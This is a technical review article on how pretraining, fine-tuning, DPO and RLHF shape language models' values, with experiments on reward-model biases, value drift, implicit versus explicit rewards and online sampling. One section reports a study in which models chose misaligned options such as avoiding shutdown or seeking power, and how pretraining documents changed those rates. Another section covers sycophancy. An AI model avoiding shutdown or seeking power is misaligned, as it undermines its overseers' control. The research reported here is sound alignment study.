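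Communion words were more common than agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families, so the two did not hold opposite values. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. When prompts asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When prompts asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse, so they may just reflect which words a model scores highly in general.

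All 54 prompts are also versions of just two questions, with three choices of adjective, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a single word.

### The same split in the language models underneath

The reward models might have acquired this split from their developers' training instead of inheriting it, so Christian and colleagues examined the language models themselves, using 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama 3.2 3B ranked the agency nouns higher by log-probability, and Gemma 2 2B ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern again reversed for the worst thing. Both the pretrained and chat versions showed this split, so it existed before either company tuned its model.

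The implicit reward that would turn Gemma's chat version into Llama's, which puts "Freedom" first and "Love" near the bottom, shows the same split. To keep junk tokens from dominating it, the researchers weighted each token's score:

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q-\log p\big)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. Suppose a junk token has $p = 10^{-12}$ and $q = 10^{-9}$, and a sensible word has $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.4$. The plain log-ratios are 6.9 and 0.69, so the junk token scores ten times as high. The weighted scores are about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for the junk token and 0.21 for the sensible word.

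The weighted score is a practical measure of how the two models differ, though it is no longer the exact reward for which Llama would be the best policy. To check it, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer such prompts with ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". When the prompt format matched the training format, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top, while the plain log-ratio did not.

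Among larger models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, and the gap generally grew with model size. This is evidence against the idea that larger models converge on one set of human values. However, some of the growth may come from the weighting, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one word produces larger scores.

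### Training on identical preferences

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the Llama and Gemma chat models, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The pairs came from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and from subsets of Unified Feedback that each contained about 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

With Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly, and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The rankings then settled, but a gap remained. Larger datasets reduced it further, though mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, about 20 times the 5,000 comparisons Ziegler and colleagues used to change GPT-2's style.

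A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from both others after training on about 106,000 pairs. During training on Skywork, its gap did not narrow and may have widened.

The gap was also striking in two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team trained on more than 630,000 preference comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the model's leanings too. The result therefore isn't evidence that 630,000 comparisons would be too few to remove those leanings in ordinary reward-model training.

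The inherited values probably persist partly because ordinary preference pairs rarely bear on whether freedom is better than love. The researchers also trained only small sets of add-on weights, and training the whole network might have changed the models' values more.

These runs began with chat models, so the inherited leanings include whatever Meta's and Google's tuning contributed. The comparison of log-probabilities is the evidence that the leanings go back to pretraining. A leaning in one-word answers may have little effect on a page of advice. Christian and colleagues cite earlier results that showed the same pattern in answers of two and nine tokens, but these are still very short.

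### How much preference tuning changes a model's values

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a choice closer to everyday conversation. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted, and the model picks one of eight replies. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose an indirect reply, such as "not amazing".

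The researchers described these choices with a formula from cognitive science:

$$P(u\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

$u$ is the reply and $s$ is the speaker's true opinion. The three $U$ terms measure how much the reply reveals about that opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it projects the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to show. The weights $\omega$ give the importance of each term, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. Fitting the formula to a model's choices gives an estimate of $\omega$ for that model.

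Murthy and colleagues trained two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of two preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led the models to put more weight on information, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, led them to put more weight on the listener's feelings. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. But Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama in every combination of dataset and training method, and training on the same data did not make the two models converge.

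DPO and PPO mostly gave similar results, possibly in part because each run went through the data only once and PPO's reward model had been trained on parts of the same two datasets. As in the reward-model experiments, companies had already tuned the starting models, so the lasting difference between them may not come only from pretraining.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) started from pretrained models instead, and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely set the values the models expressed. The study asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers on immigration even with datasets that weren't meant to teach views on it. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral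 share of those answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the supportive share by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share.

Preference tuning on UltraFeedback then changed these stances much less. DPO shifted the share of any stance by at most 13 points on the three topics for which the main text gives figures. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, although SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the stability to standard preference data, in which the two answers in a pair often differ in tone but take the same stance.

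One experiment paired a supportive answer with an opposed answer for each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were labeled as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

The researchers attribute this asymmetry to DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the preferred answer is already likely. But all pairs have the same weight when DPO begins. A simpler explanation is that DPO changes the ratio between two answers. Suppose a model supports a policy three times as often as it opposes it. Doubling the ratio in favour of support raises support from 75% to 86%. Doubling it in favour of opposition raises opposition from 25% to 40%, which is still a minority.

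The same arithmetic explains a result from October 2026. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used SFT on survey answers to give copies of a pretrained Llama model different leanings towards Democratic or Republican opinions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture of opinions removed the leanings from every copy, but DPO on a balanced mixture left them largely unchanged.

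The formula for DPO's ideal policy implies that evenly split comparisons leave the reference model's ratio between two answers unchanged. If the reference model favours one side by 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 61% of comparisons must favour the other side to restore the balance. Liu and colleagues likewise found that offsetting extreme leanings took a clear majority of opposing opinions. SFT differs because it trains the model to match the proportions in the data. The leanings in their experiment came from SFT, but the formula applies equally to any leaning in the reference model, including one left over from pretraining.

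Balanced preference data therefore don't make a model neutral. When the data were unbalanced, every combination of SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO exaggerated the majority's share on questions that the training covered. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

SFT and DPO both substantially changed how Olmo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, ranked 265 values. The ranking changed least during the final reinforcement learning stage, which used only automatically checkable rewards. SFT raised the rank of safety-related values, and DPO lowered it again. In a smaller DPO run, swapping the preferred and rejected answers produced larger changes than the original labels did. The SFT model evidently learned the swapped preferences more easily than the original ones, so a model's starting point can affect how fast it learns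 a preference as well as its final values.

Some tendencies seem to owe little to pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions lead a model to give in to an opposing opinion. Across 29 model lineages, the median similarity between the pretrained and released models' patterns was 0.03, where 1 means the same pattern. DPO checkpoints from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families were much closer to the released models, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.97. Tuning could make models give in more or less often, so it mainly formed the pattern of which questions made them do so.

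The findings on persistence and on change are compatible. WildChat can teach a model to stay neutral on almost any contested topic, but few pairs in a typical dataset would teach it to rank love above freedom. On this reading, leanings from pretraining last longest where the tuning data contain nothing that would change them.

### Changing the pretraining text

Comparing Llama with Gemma can't show which part of pretraining caused their differences, because the two also differ in design and training procedure. A causal test has to keep the design and procedure the same and change only the text or what the model learns from it.

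Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. They used an automatic classifier to score each sentence of the pretraining text for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text, they started the model from the "good" marker, so it could learn from toxic text without imitating it. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

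Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback could wait until later in training. In an experiment on leaks of personal information, a model trained with feedback markers throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), while one that switched to them halfway through scored 0.0018. This suggests that it is better not to teach unwanted behaviour in the first place, but the first model also received twice as much feedback. They conclude that the amount of feedback matters.

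Studies from 2025 changed the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues and a team at Anthropic each filtered out material about dangerous technical topics. This made models ignorant of those topics, which is useful for safety but provides little evidence about values. Maini and colleagues built broader safeguards into pretraining, which, according to Christian and colleagues, made models less vulnerable to malicious attacks than tuning afterwards did.

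In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary text, and another used ordinary text with documents removed if they discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the data. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behave badly (for one version) or well (for the other).

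Each test question presented a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or seeking power. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
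|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training for the first set of questions was close to teaching to the test, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The second set is better evidence because good behaviour carried over to new scenarios, although bad behaviour did not.

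All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make it easier to train away, so a text doesn't always affect the final model in the way its content would lead one to expect.

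This experiment is strong evidence that pretraining text can change a model's choices, and that ordinary SFT and DPO don't erase the change. But the models were small, each version had only one training run, and questions with two options are much simpler than real tasks. The tuning included little safety data about the risks in the test and no reinforcement learning. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training (midtraining) produced most of the benefit, so most of it doesn't depend on exposure from the start.

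Midtraining has had mixed results under more demanding conditions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini on documents about AI, before the model underwent reinforcement learning for capabilities. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind. In one, the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training, and realistic tests showed no clear improvement. In another, documents about a written constitution improved behaviour in held-out tasks, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning.

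Midtraining can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, before fine-tuning them. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with more than one set of values, so two models with identical fine-tuning could generalise to different values, depending on which Spec the earlier documents described.

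These experiments support the claim that pretraining gives models preferences, but not that those preferences are humanity's. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, other language models, following the researchers' plan, wrote the documents that cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The preferences a model gets from ordinary web text likewise depend on who wrote the text and which parts a company kept. They may differ from those of the people who later label preference pairs, so DPO may start from a reference model that favours answers the labellers would reject.

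## What a separate reward model adds in theory and in accuracy

DPO and RLHF use the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same preference pairs, and in principle a policy can express any reward a separate model could learn. But in most experiments, a separate (explicit) reward model predicts unseen choices better than the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much the difference affects the policies the two methods produce.

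*RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO picked the better answer in 55.4% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Four explicit reward models of about the same size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. However, the models were trained on different data, so how they compute the reward may explain little of the gap.

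### Two scores from one language model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed that difference. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so that only the formula for the score differed. The implicit models used DPO's implicit reward, and the explicit models used

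$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation, meaning the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt and answer, and $u$ is a trained vector that turns it into one score.

They did this with six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions. The table gives average accuracy on pairs not used in training.

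| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

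The explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit ones on the paraphrases and the French and Spanish translations, all written by GPT-4.1, and their lead was larger on ordinary held-out chat answers. The two kinds differed most in maths. Both were almost perfect on new problems from RewardMATH, but on maths pairs from another source the implicit models fell to near chance, while the explicit models remained just as accurate.

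Yet the implicit models trained on chat were 10 points better than the explicit ones at judging maths and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to later work. The result suggests that explicit rewards are better at recognising familiar content in unfamiliar words, but not at every kind of generalisation.

Two other differences between the formulas might have caused the gap. An implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and it adds up scores from every position in the answer instead of using only the final representation. The researchers tested both by training implicit models without a reference model and explicit models on the representations at every position, and found that neither difference explained the gap.

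### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Suppose the one-word answer "Yes" is preferred to "No" in a training pair, and the reward model is then tested on "Sure" versus "Never". To keep the mathematics simple, assume that training changes only the last layer, so the hidden representations stay fixed.

For the explicit model, a gradient step changes the score of any answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

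$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

Words affect the score changes only through their representations. Suppose the representations lie on a line, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2, "Sure" at 1.5 and "Never" at −1.8. The training answers, "Yes" and "No", differ by 4, so the four scores change in proportion to 8, −8, 6 and −7.2. The score of "Sure" rises relative to that of "Never", although neither word appeared in training.

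The implicit model's last layer has a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the gradient changes only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" may still change, because all probabilities have to add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for all one-token answers missing from the training data, so the implicit model's accuracy on them is exactly 50%.

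With longer answers, the outcome can be worse than chance. Each token $a$ in the new answer interacts with each token $b$ in a training answer. If $b$ comes from the preferred answer, the pair of tokens changes the new answer's reward in proportion to the similarity of their contexts' representations, multiplied by

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi_\theta(a\mid c_b)-\pi_\theta(b\mid c_a)+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid c_a)\,\pi_\theta(v\mid c_b)$$

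where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the prompts and earlier tokens before $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives two synonyms a probability of 0.4 each and a third word 0.2. If $a$ and $b$ are the same synonym, $\rho$ is 0.56. If they are different synonyms, $\rho$ is −0.44, so rewarding one lowers the reward of the other. Synonyms compete for the same place in a sentence, and a language model can only make one of them likelier at the expense of the rest.

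In the small experiment that produced this reversal, researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models on four language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2% because they almost always preferred disagreement. This is an extreme case, since the training data contained only eight different answers. In the larger experiment, which used thousands of varied answers, implicit models scored 60% on paraphrases and translations.

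An explicit reward model can only generalise to new wording if the language model already represents similar answers in similar ways. To check this, Razin and colleagues took the direction that best separates the training answers and tested whether it also separated the paraphrases. It separated all of them in the chat models and about 97% in the models that had only been pretrained. The pretrained models therefore already represented agreement and disagreement differently enough for a single trained vector to separate them. This fits the earlier evidence that such models represent concepts that the raw probabilities of their answers reveal poorly.

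### Recognising a cycle without being able to find one

A popular explanation for the accuracy gap is that an implicit reward model uses the same probabilities to score answers and to generate them, so training it to score correct answers higher also means training it to write them. If writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, the implicit model has a harder task to learn than a separate reward model.

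Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one can take impractically long in large networks. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write them, even for the networks in its training data.

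This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, so a correct answer can score well and remain very unlikely. To score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, a model needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a valid route once in a trillion attempts, a model whose implicit reward ranks every answer correctly may still write one only once in 45 million.

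### A matched comparison from 2026

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) made a similar comparison using known true preferences in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a reward model on top of Mistral 7B, treated its scores as the truth, and used them to relabel the HH-RLHF pairs. They then trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on the new labels, starting both from the same Pythia models with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters.

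The explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. It was also better at picking the best and worst sampled answers at every sample size tested, from 2 to 16. The second result is more reliable because picking an answer depends only on the order of the scores, while predicted probabilities also depend on their scale. Both tests may favour the explicit model somewhat, since the "true" preferences came from another explicit reward model.

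Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to flexibility. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the explicit model's last layer needs 4,096 weights to produce a score, while the implicit model's last layer, which produces token probabilities, has about 205 million. When they flipped preference labels at random, the implicit model memorised the labels completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance. A model that fits noise this easily needs more data, or something else that favours simple solutions, to find the real pattern.

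A compromise called DP3O first trains an explicit model, then runs DPO with that model's predicted probabilities mixed into the labels. Pairs that the explicit model rates as nearly even then affect the policy less than clear ones. In a controlled test, DPO won 63.3% of comparisons on average and DP3O won 68.0%. A version of DPO that repeatedly samples new answers and labels them with the explicit model won 72.7%. Using the explicit model's predictions on the existing answers therefore gave about half the benefit of the full procedure, without sampling new ones. Results were worse when an implicit model supplied the probabilities instead.

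### When the reward or the best policy is out of reach

A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy, because RLHF still has to train the policy using the model's scores. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out when RLHF or DPO produces the better policy, assuming unlimited preference data and training that always finds the best solution. They measure a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

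The remaining question is whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the language model can represent the best policy.

| | Best policy within the language model's reach | Best policy out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward within the reward model's reach** | RLHF and DPO both find the best policy | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may do worse |
| **True reward out of reach** | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may do worse | Either may win |

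When both are within reach, the original derivation of DPO applies and the two methods end at the same policy.

When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the reward exactly and then searches for the available policy with the highest reward. DPO chooses the available policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different policy. Gopalan and colleagues give a one-parameter counterexample of this case, in which DPO made the best answer less likely. Shi and colleagues add that collecting new comparisons on the policy's own answers (online DPO) does not always fix this.

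When the policy model can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true rewards, the separate reward model limits RLHF's accuracy. In the example with answers A, B and C, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the reward model is too crude to distinguish B from C. It gives them equal scores, so RLHF keeps the reference model's ratio between them and writes B one and a half times as often as C. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so it can learn from the comparisons that people prefer C. This limitation is realistic, since InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy.

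When the reward model can't represent the true reward and the policy network can't represent the optimal policy, the outcome depends on which method's reward is more accurate. If the two networks can express the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO produce equally good policies, and online DPO can beat both because it compares answers from the current policy.

Small experiments with GPT-2 matched these predictions. The researchers used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward and restricted either the policy or the reward model by freezing layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true reward and a restricted policy, and worse when it had a restricted reward model and a fully trainable policy.

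Bad labels can have a similar effect to a restricted reward model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels, a version of DPO trained on an explicit reward model's judgements of new answers still won 54.4% of comparisons, against 49.1% for ordinary DPO. With 45% flipped, it won only 11.3%, against 37.6% for ordinary DPO. Each round of training pushed the policy further towards the reward model's mistakes.

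### How many comparisons each method needs

With limited data, the difficulty of what each network has to learn also matters. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy has to judge every next token by what may follow it. If the reference model's own probabilities are kept as a separate factor, the best policy has to learn the following value for each token before the last:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})}\left[\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_{t+1},a)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

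For the last token, $Q^*$ is simply the reward of the answer.

Suppose a first word can lead to two endings with rewards of 0 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reference model finds the endings equally likely, the first word has a value of 1.43. If it gives the better ending a probability of only 0.1, the value falls to 0.49, even though human preferences between the endings have not changed. The policy's target therefore depends on both human preferences and the reference model's probabilities, and a simple reward can produce a complicated target.

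Shi and colleagues use this to prove a difference in sample size. Their task has answers of two tokens, described by $d$ features, and only $k$ features matter for the reward of the first token. This resembles fitting only the last layer of a reward model. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey of RLHF, describe that as a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features, with $d$ equal to 4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,288 for GPT-3. After $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the difference between two answers' rewards is of the order

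$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for a reward model},\qquad\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 83. Ignoring constants, the reward model then needs about a fiftieth of the comparisons that DPO needs for the same accuracy. DPO can't take advantage of the sparsity as the reward model can, because the policy's target depends on all 4,096 features.

The practical advantage is probably much smaller. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. For a model with 4,096 features, that is 172 to 307 features, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 50 to a factor of 1.6 to 2.9.

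The proof also requires conditions that are rarely met in practice. It shows that DPO's error is this large only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, which is about 17 million comparisons when $d$ is 4,096. The reward model's rate assumes a method that gives weight to at most $k$ features, and searching for the best $k$ of 4,096 is impractical. An efficient method has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ with $d^2$ comparisons. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method.

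The experiments match the result in direction, though not in size. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, an explicit reward model built on GPT-2 outperformed DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce, both at judging which answer was better overall and which was safer.

### Why reinforcement learning can help without adding information

A reward model contains no information about people beyond the pairs it learned from, and the answers that the policy samples during training add no new human judgements. From this point of view, training a reward model and then a policy can only lose information compared with training the policy directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, training finds the exact optimum,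 and the language model can represent the resulting policy.

The experiments contradict the theorem's practical implication. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO's loss throughout, so that the comparison did not depend on the choice of algorithm. The offline version learned directly from pairs of summaries that people had compared. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Online training produced better summaries, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers reduced the amount of human data.

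They then tested several possible reasons.

- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find even if they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling barely improved the results.
- **More varied data.** Reward models might be better at learning from a wide mixture of answers. But a round of online training still improved the DPO model when all the human-style pairs came from a single policy, with GPT-4o as the labeller.
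- **Better generalisation to new answers.** Explicit reward models were indeed better at picking the best of many sampled answers. They were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset, which leaves the question of why they learn better in the first place.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a separate reward model helps by narrowing the search for a policy. On their account, judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and a network trained on preference pairs tends to find simple rules first, so it can learn a good reward model from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs by accident.

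Some of their evidence supports the premise. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network.

If this account is right, the advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the model summarised each post in two words, and online training added at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words from a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

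The Hamiltonian cycle test is a serious problem for the part of Swamy and colleagues' account that uses the difficulty of generation to explain why implicit rewards are less accurate on held-out pairs. Generating a cycle is far harder than checking one, yet the implicit reward model was slightly more accurate than the separate one. Reliance on wording explains the accuracy gap better, and it correctly predicted results on paraphrases.

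The test does not refute the claim about policies. The model that recognised 99.3% of valid routes could not write one, so it would have been useless as a DPO policy for the task. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF, but suggest that DPO's reliance on wording may be another cause. Reinforcement learning might not have solved the cycle task either, since a policy that never writes a valid route has no successes to learn from.

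The ROUGE-L result does not distinguish between the two explanations, because ROUGE-L rewards exact words and so should not disadvantage a method that relies on wording. The result for two-word summaries supports Swamy and colleagues more. The proof that implicit rewards fail on unseen words concerns very short answers, so that failure should persist in two-word summaries. The rival explanation could still hold if two-word summaries mostly reuse words from the training pairs.

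### Coverage and sampling during training

Sampling can also help independently of labels, because it extends RLHF's KL penalty to answers outside the preference pairs. DPO's loss does not include those answers. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the reference model's answers represent those another policy might generate.

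Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all answers. Global coverage requires a limit $C$ on this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF.

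The proof uses three answers, one of which the reference model never writes. Suppose the reference model writes each of the other two half the time, and the best policy would write them 60% and 40% of the time. A policy that writes them 54% and 36% of the time, and the third answer 10% of the time, has the same DPO loss as the best policy because the ratio between the first two answers is the same. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the reference model never writes the third answer. This can happen even if the implicit reward is nearly correct for every answer the reference model writes.

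RLHF avoids this as long as the reward model's scores have a limit, which engineers often impose by clipping them. If no score is above $R'$ or below $-R'$, then the best policy for those scores satisfies

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy stays within this distance, so coverage beyond it does not matter. If the reward's mean squared error is $\varepsilon$, both methods fall short of the best policy by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but RLHF can use the smaller, local value of $C$.

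For a real language model, global coverage requires too large a $C$ to be useful. There are $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. $C$ must then be at least $10^{470}$, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The local value is never larger than the global one, but it can also be enormous, because a small KL divergence still allows a few answers to become far more likely. The theorem is therefore more convincing as an explanation of a weakness of DPO than as a guarantee that RLHF will succeed.

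Poor coverage is sometimes harmless because networks generalize between related answers. Song and colleagues describe a model with three equally likely answers, in which the features of the second lie halfway between those of the first and third. Suppose people prefer the second answer to the first, and no training pair contains the third. DPO moves the model away from the first answer and toward the second, which also favors the third because it lies further in the same direction. The probabilities might change from one third each to 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The second answer becomes less likely despite being preferred to the first, but the model has improved if people like the third answer best. Whether this likelihood displacement helps or harms depends on how well the network's features match what people want.

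If the missing penalty is the problem, one can restore it without a reward model. HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on unlabeled answers that the policy samples during training. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both win rates remained below published results for PPO on this task, so the penalty seems to account for only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues draw the same conclusion, since online training beat offline training in their experiments even when both used the same form of penalty.

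He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, describe choosing between DPO and RLHF as choosing between two sources of error. DPO learns from human labels on a fixed set of answers, while RLHF learns from the policy's current answers but uses a reward model's estimates as labels. In their experiment on HH-RLHF, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, while its win rate against that model rose and then fell. With GRPO, the reward score and the win rate rose together over the range they tested. But while both policies stayed close to the reference model, DPO had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Human labels seem to be more useful when the policy's answers are similar to those people have judged, and sampling becomes more useful as the policy moves away from those answers.

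## DPO against reinforcement learning in experiments and in practice

In the original experiments, DPO did better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at summarising. Other groups repeated the comparison in 2024 with more carefully tuned PPO, and PPO usually did better. The results disagree partly because the two methods may also differ in what data they learn from, which labellers they use, or whether the model keeps writing new answers during training.

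### The 2023 experiments

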